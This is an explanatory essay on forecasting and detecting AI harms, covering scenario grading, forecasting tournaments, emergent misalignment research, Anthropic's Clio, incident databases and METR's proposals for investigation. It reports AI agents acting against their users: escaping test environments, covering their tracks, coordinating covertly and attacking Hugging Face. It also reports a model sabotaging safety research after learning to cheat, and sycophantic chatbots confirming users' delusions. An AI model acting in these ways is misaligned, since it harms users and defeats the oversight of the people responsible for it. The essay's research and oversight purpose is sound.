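The grading gave too little attention to one prediction about harm. In the scenario, AI in late 2025 is often sycophantic towards *researchers*, but AI in public use no longer causes incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. Three weeks after the scenario came out, OpenAI released its flattering version of ChatGPT, and the lawsuits over users' deaths followed later that year. The scenario had predicted sycophancy, but as a problem for researchers rather than the public. The only possible counterexample the AI Futures Project discusses is the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok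 called itself "MechaHitler", and the project leaves open whether that counts, because users had partly prompted it.

### Grading the events of 2026

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared the scenario with events up to April. In the scenario, training an AI to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. That April, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and said this ability had come from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic gave the model to only about 40 organisations, while in the scenario OpenBrain starts keeping a model to itself in January 2027.

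Other parallels are looser. In the scenario, the leading company sidelines or dismisses "AI safety sympathizers" among its staff in 2027. FutureSearch compares this to the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a judge later blocked. Both involve hostility to people who worry about safety, but the real dispute was between a government and a company. A scorer who accepts matches this loose will find many in any long story. FutureSearch says it can't measure how many of the details were right. Its forecasters also helped write the timeline forecast behind the scenario, although they expected slower progress than its main authors did.

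In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded their work again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. Some of the rise from 65 per cent may be because they dropped older predictions, including the one about the software test on which progress had been so slow.

The AI Futures Project thought the section on early 2026, which is about automated coding, was "very on-point". The section on mid-2026 did worse. In the story, China merges its AI projects under state direction, but as far as the AI Futures Project could tell, this had not happened. OpenBrain is also well protected against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by then in the scenario. The AI Futures Project doubted that any real company was that well protected, because Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against AI agents. OpenAI's own agents had taken control of part of its computing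 systems the month before.

By autumn, some measures were ahead of the scenario. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, noted that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used new estimates from METR to calculate that AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their statistical model.

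They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that METR's report is about automating AI research and contains no evidence that this would quickly produce AI that is better than experts at everything else. The scenario's good record on 2025 and early 2026 can't settle this dispute, because it concerns events that have not happened yet.

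Every overall score for "AI 2027" comes from its authors. They published their methods and reported their misses, and their grading for 2025 was stricter than the outside check. But they also chose what to count and what to drop. The next grading could be more convincing if an independent panel did it, especially if the panel fixed the list of predictions in advance.

### What detail costs

Every step added to a story makes the whole story less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is

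0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or 11 per cent. Even at 95 per cent per step it would be only 60 per cent. Kokotajlo accepts this and says that a full story is bound to get many things wrong. It is fairer to grade a scenario step by step, as he and his colleagues do, than to ask whether the whole of it came true.

A scenario can also move too fast if its writer always picks the most likely next step. Suppose five inventions must come one after another, and each has a 60 per cent chance of taking six months and a 40 per cent chance of taking eighteen. If the writer picks the more likely time for each, all five will arrive within two and a half years. But the chance of all five being that quick is only about 8 per cent, and the median total is four and a half years. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat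 later.

Readers, however, tend to find a detailed story more believable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1983 with 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. Yet the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for the second and 0.14 per cent for the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension that the first group had not thought of or had not taken seriously.

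Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in 1994 with support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how much evidence for it comes to mind. If *s* stands for support, the judged probability that A is true and not B is

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Breaking a description into parts usually increases its total support, because each part brings something new to mind. In one of their experiments, people estimated that 58 per cent of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Others gave separate estimates of 22 per cent for heart disease, 18 per cent for cancer and 33 per cent for other natural causes, a total of 73 per cent.

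The same theory explains why the students underestimated the missing branches of the car diagram, since a cause that nobody names has little support. The larger number isn't always too high, because if people had overlooked a real danger, naming its parts may bring their estimate closer to the truth. Scenario writing corrects neglect by the same process that produces exaggeration, and readers can't tell from the estimate alone which has happened.

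The political scientist Philip Tetlock tested scenarios on experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked them to consider possible futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan. After they had thought through the scenarios in detail, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over one, when the total should never exceed one. The effect was strongest among the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and were generally his better forecasters. They were good at seeing how each future could come about, so they judged too many of them likely.

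Kokotajlo told Collier that one reason to write scenarios is that people sometimes dismiss a possibility as crazy, then write it out, see that every step makes sense, and take it more seriously. He added that writing can also reveal holes in a plot that the author can't fix. Both surely happen, but Tetlock's experiments suggest that the first will happen too often, because a competent writer can make the steps of many incompatible futures seem sensible.

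Making the probabilities add up to 100 per cent is a partial remedy. If an expert gives three rival futures probabilities of 60, 50 and 40 per cent, the total is 150 per cent, and dividing each by 1.5 brings them to 40, 33 and 27. Someone who reads a single gripping scenario has no total to check, which is a good reason to follow Kahn and Wack and write several.

### Assuming the plan has failed

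A premortem takes less time than writing a scenario. In the exercise, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team imagines that its plan has failed badly. Each member privately writes down reasons for the failure, then the team shares them and looks for ways to strengthen the plan. This lets people voice doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal.

In a 2007 article for the *Harvard Business Review*, Klein wrote that imagining an event has already occurred improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Many guides to premortems repeat the figure. Klein credited it to a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, but their experiments could not have shown this. They asked people to explain hypothetical events, then counted and classified the explanations. Because the events never took place, nobody could check which reasons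 were correct.

Mitchell and colleagues found that people gave longer explanations, with more concrete events, when an outcome was certain than when it was only possible. Certainty mattered more than whether the event was in the past or the future. A team leader should therefore say "this has failed" rather than "this might fail", but should not expect the extra reasons to be 30 per cent more accurate.

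Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the whole technique in 2010. They gave 178 people a plan for handling a flu epidemic and compared a premortem with an ordinary critique, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons alone, and no exercise. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan the most. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people had been too confident, and the experiment could not establish that because nobody carried out the plan. The experiment also did not test whether a premortem finds more of the failures that later occur.

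A premortem also depends on which failure the team imagines. A safety team that assumes an AI has seized power will look for ways that could happen, and is unlikely to think of a teenager who confides in a chatbot. In early 2025 OpenAI could instead have told its staff: "It is November, and several families are suing us over what ChatGPT said to their relatives. What happened?" The staff would then have been told who was harmed, which forecasters got wrong in most of the six cases, and would have had to work out how the harm came about, which they knew a good deal about.

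Nobody has tested whether starting from victims helps teams anticipate more of the harms that occur, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could give half the safety teams in a study the usual instruction and the other half a list of possible victims, including people who never use the product. A year after launch, they could count how many of the actual harms each team had predicted. They would also have to count the predicted harms that had not occurred.

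## Forecasting tournaments and structured disagreement

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions and the organisers score every answer against what happens, whereas scenario writers choose which events to describe and often grade the results themselves. Each tournament question has a deadline and a rule for settling it. An example is "Will an AI reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of July 2025?" Forecasters give a probability and their reasons, read each other's reasons, and can change their answers until the question closes.

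Tournaments expose vague and overconfident forecasters, but they test only the answers to questions that somebody thought to ask. If no question covers people becoming dependent on a chatbot, even a perfect forecaster has no way to warn about it. A tournament can correct the ranking or date of a threat that forecasters are already considering, but it doesn't by itself identify new threats.

### Scoring one question

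A common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, from 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right to 1 for one who was certain and wrong.

AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament, one group of forecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and another 8.6 per cent. The table treats each group's figure as a single forecast.

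| Forecast | Score, given that AI reached gold standard | Score if it had not |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 10 per cent chance, and says so, expects a score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. They expect a worse score if they say zero to sound confident (0.10) or 30 per cent to sound cautious (0.13). But a bad score on one question proves little, because events with a 2.3 per cent chance do sometimes happen, so organisers need to ask many questions.

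### The 2022 tournament

Those forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It lasted four months and had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Eighty were superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) and 89 were experts, mostly in particular risks such as AI or pandemics. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

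*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other much. The institute's researchers chose the questions, so the tournament could not show which risks the participants would have raised themselves.

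Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. On four questions, about the mathematical olympiad and three tests of language models' knowledge and reasoning, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and experts 24.6 per cent. The median superforecaster expected AI's first olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert in 2030.

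The same improvement in language models lay behind all four mistakes, so they were not independent. The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general, since they expected much faster progress than occurred in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in removing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than if they had assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate.

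The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term risk, so these scores are little help in deciding whom to believe about extinction.

A survey from the same summer contained a similar error. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander describes how Katja Grace asked hundreds of published AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. By his count, AI had reached nine by the following year, all earlier than the median researcher expected. ChatGPT reached five of them about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected those five to take four to ten years.

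Even when somebody thought to ask a question, the answer could depend mostly on its wording. In Grace's 2016 survey, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. When she asked about every occupation instead, the median answer was 2138.

### Ahead of the tests, behind in the laboratory

The Forecasting Research Institute later asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 leading forecasters, how language models might change the risk of an epidemic. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert gave a 0.3 per cent chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

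Most participants thought AI would not do this until after 2030. In April 2025 the institute and a partner organisation, SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model already could. The experts had misjudged the date by at least five years, and by their own reasoning the risk was about five times their headline figure. Their forecast was still useful because they had already estimated what the risk would be if AI reached this level. They had also judged that protecting models against jailbreaks and requiring screening of synthetic DNA orders would together remove most of the extra risk.

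Forecasters erred in the other direction on a later trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Some of the novices, chosen at random, could use language models as well as the internet. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the results with 77 people's forecasts.

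| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| **Novices who completed all three main tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Only about nine novices succeeded in total, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and newer models are far better than the mid-2025 ones it used. Still, the forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, and the trial found no effect close to that size. The two studies suggest that people underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the laboratory. Questions about tests are popular because they are easy to settle, but answering one correctly may be of little help in predicting harm.

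After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

### Two camps that barely moved

Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 to find out whether people in the 2022 tournament had disagreed about extinction because they had not listened to each other properly. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to pin down why they disagree. The researchers recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were much less worried. The worried group were AI safety researchers and other specialists, and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended some of the worried participants.

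Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Members of the two groups met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for questions that might settle their dispute. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments well.

The two groups still disagreed almost as much as before. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited how politicians and the public had responded to AI that spring, not the sceptics' arguments.

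The participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions whose answers might change minds by 2030. The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

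It sounds like very little, but a consistent forecaster can't expect to move far. Suppose a sceptic gives catastrophe a 1 per cent chance, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that METR will find such an AI. If METR does, she will raise her estimate to 3.37 per cent, and if not, she will lower it to 0.41 per cent. Weighted by their chances, the two come to

0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1

which is where she started. If they came to more, she should raise her estimate now, without waiting for METR. For the same reason, someone at 0.1 per cent can't think there is more than a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 1 per cent.

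The two groups also differed on what evidence would change their minds. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, so they would respond most to lethal new technologies or to an AI that harmfully sought power in the real world. OpenAI's agents came close to part of that description when they attacked Hugging Face. The worried group cared more about whether alignment research was succeeding. Near-term economic effects would not have changed either group's views much.

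Much of the dispute was about timing. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of some severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. But the median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

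Scientists who run experiments with their opponents report more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said nobody had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. These scientists had new data to argue about, while the 22 forecasters must wait until 2030 for most of theirs.

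### A result that few people expected

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a finding they called emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they came across it. They trained several models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw but doesn't mention it.

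The trained GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as the researchers expected. It rated the code's security at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. When they then asked it harmless questions on unrelated subjects, it replied that AIs should enslave humans, and advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins containing antifreeze.

The model gave malicious answers 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the effect disappeared when the team trained the model on secure code instead. It mostly disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to study it in a security class. So the flaws alone were not enough to cause the effect, and it seemed to matter that the assistant was deceiving someone.

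Evans knew of no theory that had predicted this. His team had also described the experiment to some people without revealing the outcome and asked what would happen, and they did not expect the result. He called it "a little survey" and gave no figures, so it is weak evidence of how surprised researchers were. But the people he asked missed the result even though someone had already written the question for them, an advantage no earlier forecaster had.

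Some researchers now think the result should not have been so surprising. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close questions were to the training examples in a model's internal representations before any harmful training. The closer a question was, the more malicious the model's answer tended to be after that training (the average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73). Rewriting the training data in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the effect by about half on average. Their method can predict which questions will get bad answers. But they applied it to kinds of training that others had already found to cause the effect, so it does not show that anyone would have thought to look for the effect beforehand.

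Others doubt how much the rates mean:

- *Position* (2026) reports misaligned answers 5.9 and 4.5 per cent of the time after training on odd aesthetic or scatological preferences, with nothing malicious in the data.
- *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it brittle. A few good examples seemed to cure a model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers had different lengths.
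- *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single rate depends on who judges the answers, where they draw the line and which questions they ask.

These complications don't make the original finding false. Researchers at Anthropic later saw something similar in more realistic training, when a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also tried to sabotage safety research. But the complications show how hard it would have been to write a fair tournament question. "Will training on insecure code make a model malicious?" has no definite answer until someone specifies the model, the test questions, the judge and the threshold.

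### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas she named an easier task, which she gave about an 80 per cent chance, and a harder one, which she gave about 20 per cent. She scored them early, as of 13 August, in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Easier task (80%) | By August | Harder task (20%) | By August |
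|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Planning | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
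| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be done by the end of December. By August AI was near that total, and she judged that it was reaching milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. She had underestimated progress most in mathematics, as the 2022 forecasters had. But ten forecasts are too few to say much about her skill. Even if each of the five easier tasks had exactly an 80 per cent chance of being done and the tasks were independent, all five would be done about a third of the time.

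Cotra noted that she picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Forecasters who want clear scores will tend to make the same choice, which steers them away from questions about harm. None of her ten questions covered what agents might do without permission, which is what surprised her about the Hugging Face attack in July.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, shows the same gap over a longer period. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. It did better on companies' products than on governments and investors, and says its misses were more often about timing than direction. It lists only three forecasts under the topic of safety.

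### Getting better questions

One proposal is to reward people for new questions as well as for accurate answers. Rosenberg and colleagues measure a question's value by how much its answer is expected to change someone's forecast. They used this measure to look for signs of an existential catastrophe, and for that purpose a question about teenagers who confide in chatbots would have almost no value. The same measure could be applied to a different forecast, such as how many people an AI product will seriously injure in the next two years, and the question about teenagers might then rank near the top.

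A simpler scheme would reward questions about harms that later occur and that nobody else had listed. It would need to deduct points for each entry, or people would submit hundreds. If the organisers deducted one point for every entry and awarded 20 for a success, people would expect to gain only from questions about harms they thought had more than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. That would also discourage questions about unlikely disasters. The organisers could offer larger rewards for worse harms, but this would not work for extinction, because no one would survive to receive the reward.

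The Inverse Scaling Prize is somewhat encouraging because one of its winning entries was a form of prompt injection. But its organisers could check entries within weeks, while a question about harm may take years to settle.

The other proposal is an open round, in which the organisers show participants the full list of questions and ask what is missing. This is easy to run but may not be enough. As Russo and Kolzow found with the car diagram, people overlook missing causes mainly because those causes don't come to mind, and asking the same forecasters to think again may not change that. It would probably work better to ask people with different experience, such as teachers, nurses or fraud investigators, and to collect their suggestions before showing them the list.

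Neither the 2022 tournament nor the collaboration that followed it tested either proposal. The collaboration let participants write questions, but it had no comparison group that couldn't, and it judged the questions by their relevance to catastrophe. It therefore can't show whether rewards or open rounds would have led participants to name more of the harms that later occurred.

Organisers could also ask forecasters how much they think the list leaves out. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that most uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance, not chance, and illustrates the difference with a die that has a star on one side and might have one on each of three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6, and a single number would hide that range. A forecaster could say that known routes give a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident, but that unknown ones might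 raise the total to 10 per cent. Readers would then see that the forecaster thought there were unknown routes, even if nobody could name them.

AI may eventually help predict surprises in training. *Training model to predict its own generalization* describes models that learn to answer questions like "What will happen if I am trained on these examples?" They did better than models without this training at predicting emergent misalignment, but that effect is now known, and the researchers have not yet tested the method on cases that are hard to predict. If it works on those, a company could run it on every set of training data before use, without anyone first having to suspect that insecure code might be dangerous.

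## Learning from real use, incident records and outsiders

The American company Epic sells hospitals a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Comparing the tool's output with what happened to patients was enough to find this failure, even if nobody had predicted it.

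Developers can look for other AI harms in the same way, by studying how people use a product, keeping records of what goes wrong, and letting outsiders investigate. These methods can in principle turn up harms that nobody has named yet, which forecasting questions cannot cover.

### How Clio sorts conversations

AI companies hold millions of conversations that show how people use chatbots, but having people read them would invade users' privacy and take far more staff than any company has. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's solution, in which language models read the conversations and researchers see only summaries of large groups of conversations.

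Suppose a user writes, "My sister Ana in Porto has hardly eaten since her divorce. What could I cook for her?" Clio handles the conversation in five steps:

1. A model summarises the conversation without names or other private details, for example as "wants recipes for a relative with little appetite".
2. Software converts the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby positions.
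3. A standard method called k-means divides the map into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centre points and assigns each summary to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its summaries, and repeats both steps until the groups settle.
4. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description, such as "suggest meals for people who are ill or grieving".
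5. Clio arranges the groups, of which there may be thousands, under broader headings that researchers can explore.

Several safeguards protect Ana's privacy. The models have instructions to leave out private details, Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes descriptions that still contain private information. In 2026 Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from data it planned to publish, and they could not. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that safeguards of this kind can leak private information.

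Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's sorting on almost 20,000 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. Clio put 94 per cent under the right heading, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio can find patterns that no single conversation reveals. Many accounts were asking Anthropic's chatbot Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but together they exposed a spam network, which Anthropic shut down. For this kind of safety work, the company turns off some of the privacy safeguards so it can trace accounts. Clio also revealed mistakes by Anthropic's other safety software, which had flagged job applicants' CVs and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful but often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

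Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic used Clio to look for misuse it had not foreseen. Most of what the company removed was ordinary campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

These discoveries were useful, but spam and campaign leaflets are not new kinds of harm. For serious harms, Clio is limited because it needs many similar conversations to form a group, so it can miss a single disastrous case, and because it analyses what people typed, not what they did afterwards.

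### Conversations that may weaken people's judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for the harms that forecasters missed. The study analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that might lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. A model rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe.

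| What the conversation might distort | Example of a severe case | Rated severe | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Moral judgements | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

These percentages are small, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent is 76,000 conversations. The risk was concentrated in certain subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

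In some conversations, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to users who believed that intelligence agencies were following them. In others, it wrote every message a user sent to a romantic partner. Some users regretted sending the messages, and one complaint was "it wasn't me". Users gave the riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A signal based on thumbs-up ratings had helped make ChatGPT sycophantic in April 2025.

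The ratings are rough. The model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale even random ratings would be that close in 10 of 16 possible combinations. The descriptions of groups need more caution. Anthropic warns in the *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that these descriptions tend to overstate harm, and may, for instance, turn ordinary agreement into "uncritical sycophancy". It also advises against using the size of groups to judge how common a harm is. The percentages in the table come from direct ratings, so this problem largely doesn't affect them. But Sharma and colleagues used group sizes to conclude that flattery was the most common way chatbots distorted beliefs, so that result is less certain.

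Since the researchers chose their categories in advance, the study mostly measured a known harm. The one surprise was that, while looking for users who treated the chatbot as their master, they also found users who made it call *them* "Master". The researchers could not see how a delusion grows over months, because privacy rules limited them to one conversation at a time.

Outsiders may ask questions that a company would not. In spring 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each (Anthropic, 2026). The Stanford group found that more than half of conversations involved work that affected other people or was hard to undo, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mostly give AI low-stakes tasks. A threat model based on the earlier research would have underestimated the damage a wrong answer could do.

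However, the outsiders could not read the conversations, so they had no direct way to notice when a badly worded question produced misleading groups. Anthropic removed the results of one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected this had happened.

### Records of what went wrong

Anyone can submit a news report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group reports about the same event. Its founders modelled it on the American database of aviation accidents. By 2023 it held more than 2,000 reports on over 400 incidents.

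Incident records are useful because failures repeat. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) gives examples. Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's software labelled Black men as primates in 2021. YouTube recommended violent videos to children in 2017, and TikTok recommended dangerous "blackout challenge" videos to young users in 2021.

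The computer scientist Kristian Hammond suggests in CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm* that developers look for older products with a business model similar to their own. A chatbot company that did this in 2024 would have found social media feeds, which also learned from users' immediate reactions.

Feffer and colleagues tried the database in a university course on AI and society. During an 80-minute class, each student explored ten incidents, chose one, and wrote down who was responsible and who was harmed. Teams of four then searched for an incident missing from the database and submitted it. Afterwards the students had a better sense of how serious AI harms were and felt more urgency about preventing them. The trial was small, had no comparison group, and measured awareness of past harms rather than skill at anticipating new ones.

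The database also lists near misses, but only those that become public, whereas aviation and healthcare have formal systems for reporting near misses. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. By that definition, the notes OpenAI's agents left for one another in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, were a reportable incident.

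METR had collected similar cases by then. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from leading developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had broken out of their test environments, and others had tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied non-public information for the report. These smaller failures included much of what the agents did in July, though not cooperation on such a scale.

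### What an independent investigation needs

METR published its proposals for investigating such incidents on 28 July 2026 (METR, *Updates*). It wants investigators to establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It also wants them to explain the behaviour by tracing it to particular training runs, and to check whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause.

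The inquiry at OpenAI the following month fell well short of this.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts of the relevant incidents | Transcripts mostly from 7 to 13 July |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | No chance to investigate the training |

METR would also like researchers to retrain the model without parts of its training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. It accepts that a full investigation could take months.

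Companies currently set the terms of outside review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's account of its own risks on behalf of METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, but a less cooperative company could have suppressed the findings. The evaluation group Apollo Research wants outsiders to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development.

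In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence about air crashes, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records, so investigators don't have to rely on an airline's goodwill. A proposal quoted by Common Dreams would have Congress create a similar system for AI, with clear triggers for opening an investigation and legal protection for some confidential information.

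Such powers would have solved most of the problems in the table. But a duty to preserve evidence after an accident would not have saved the agents' early messages, because OpenAI had erased them before the attack began. AI companies would have to keep such records routinely, just as aircraft carry flight recorders. AI investigators would also have the great advantage of being able to put the same model in the same situation a thousand times, provided the company had kept the model.

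### Asking people whom experts leave out

To bring overlooked harms to mind, several tools prompt developers with one affected group after another.

The best known is AHA! (Anticipating Harms of AI), which Zana Buçinca and colleagues described in 2023. It pairs each group of people a system might affect with each common way that AI misbehaves, and turns each pair into the start of a short story, such as, "The system wrongly rejects a qualified applicant," for a hiring system. Crowd workers and a language model then describe the harm that follows. This produced 4,113 examples for five uses of AI. The crowd's and the model's answers together included more varied harms than either set alone. Nine professionals who reviewed the results found harms and affected groups they believed they would not have thought of.

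*Farsight* (2024) presents a similar tool, which shows developers related news reports and possible harms while they build an application. People who used it anticipated significantly more harms than people with existing resources, and the harms were of similar quality. The tool also suggested harms to people who would never use the product, such as pupils who feel left behind because they don't have a maths app. Some participants argued that these should not count, but excluding them would also exclude the harm to a woman whose face someone puts into a sexual deepfake.

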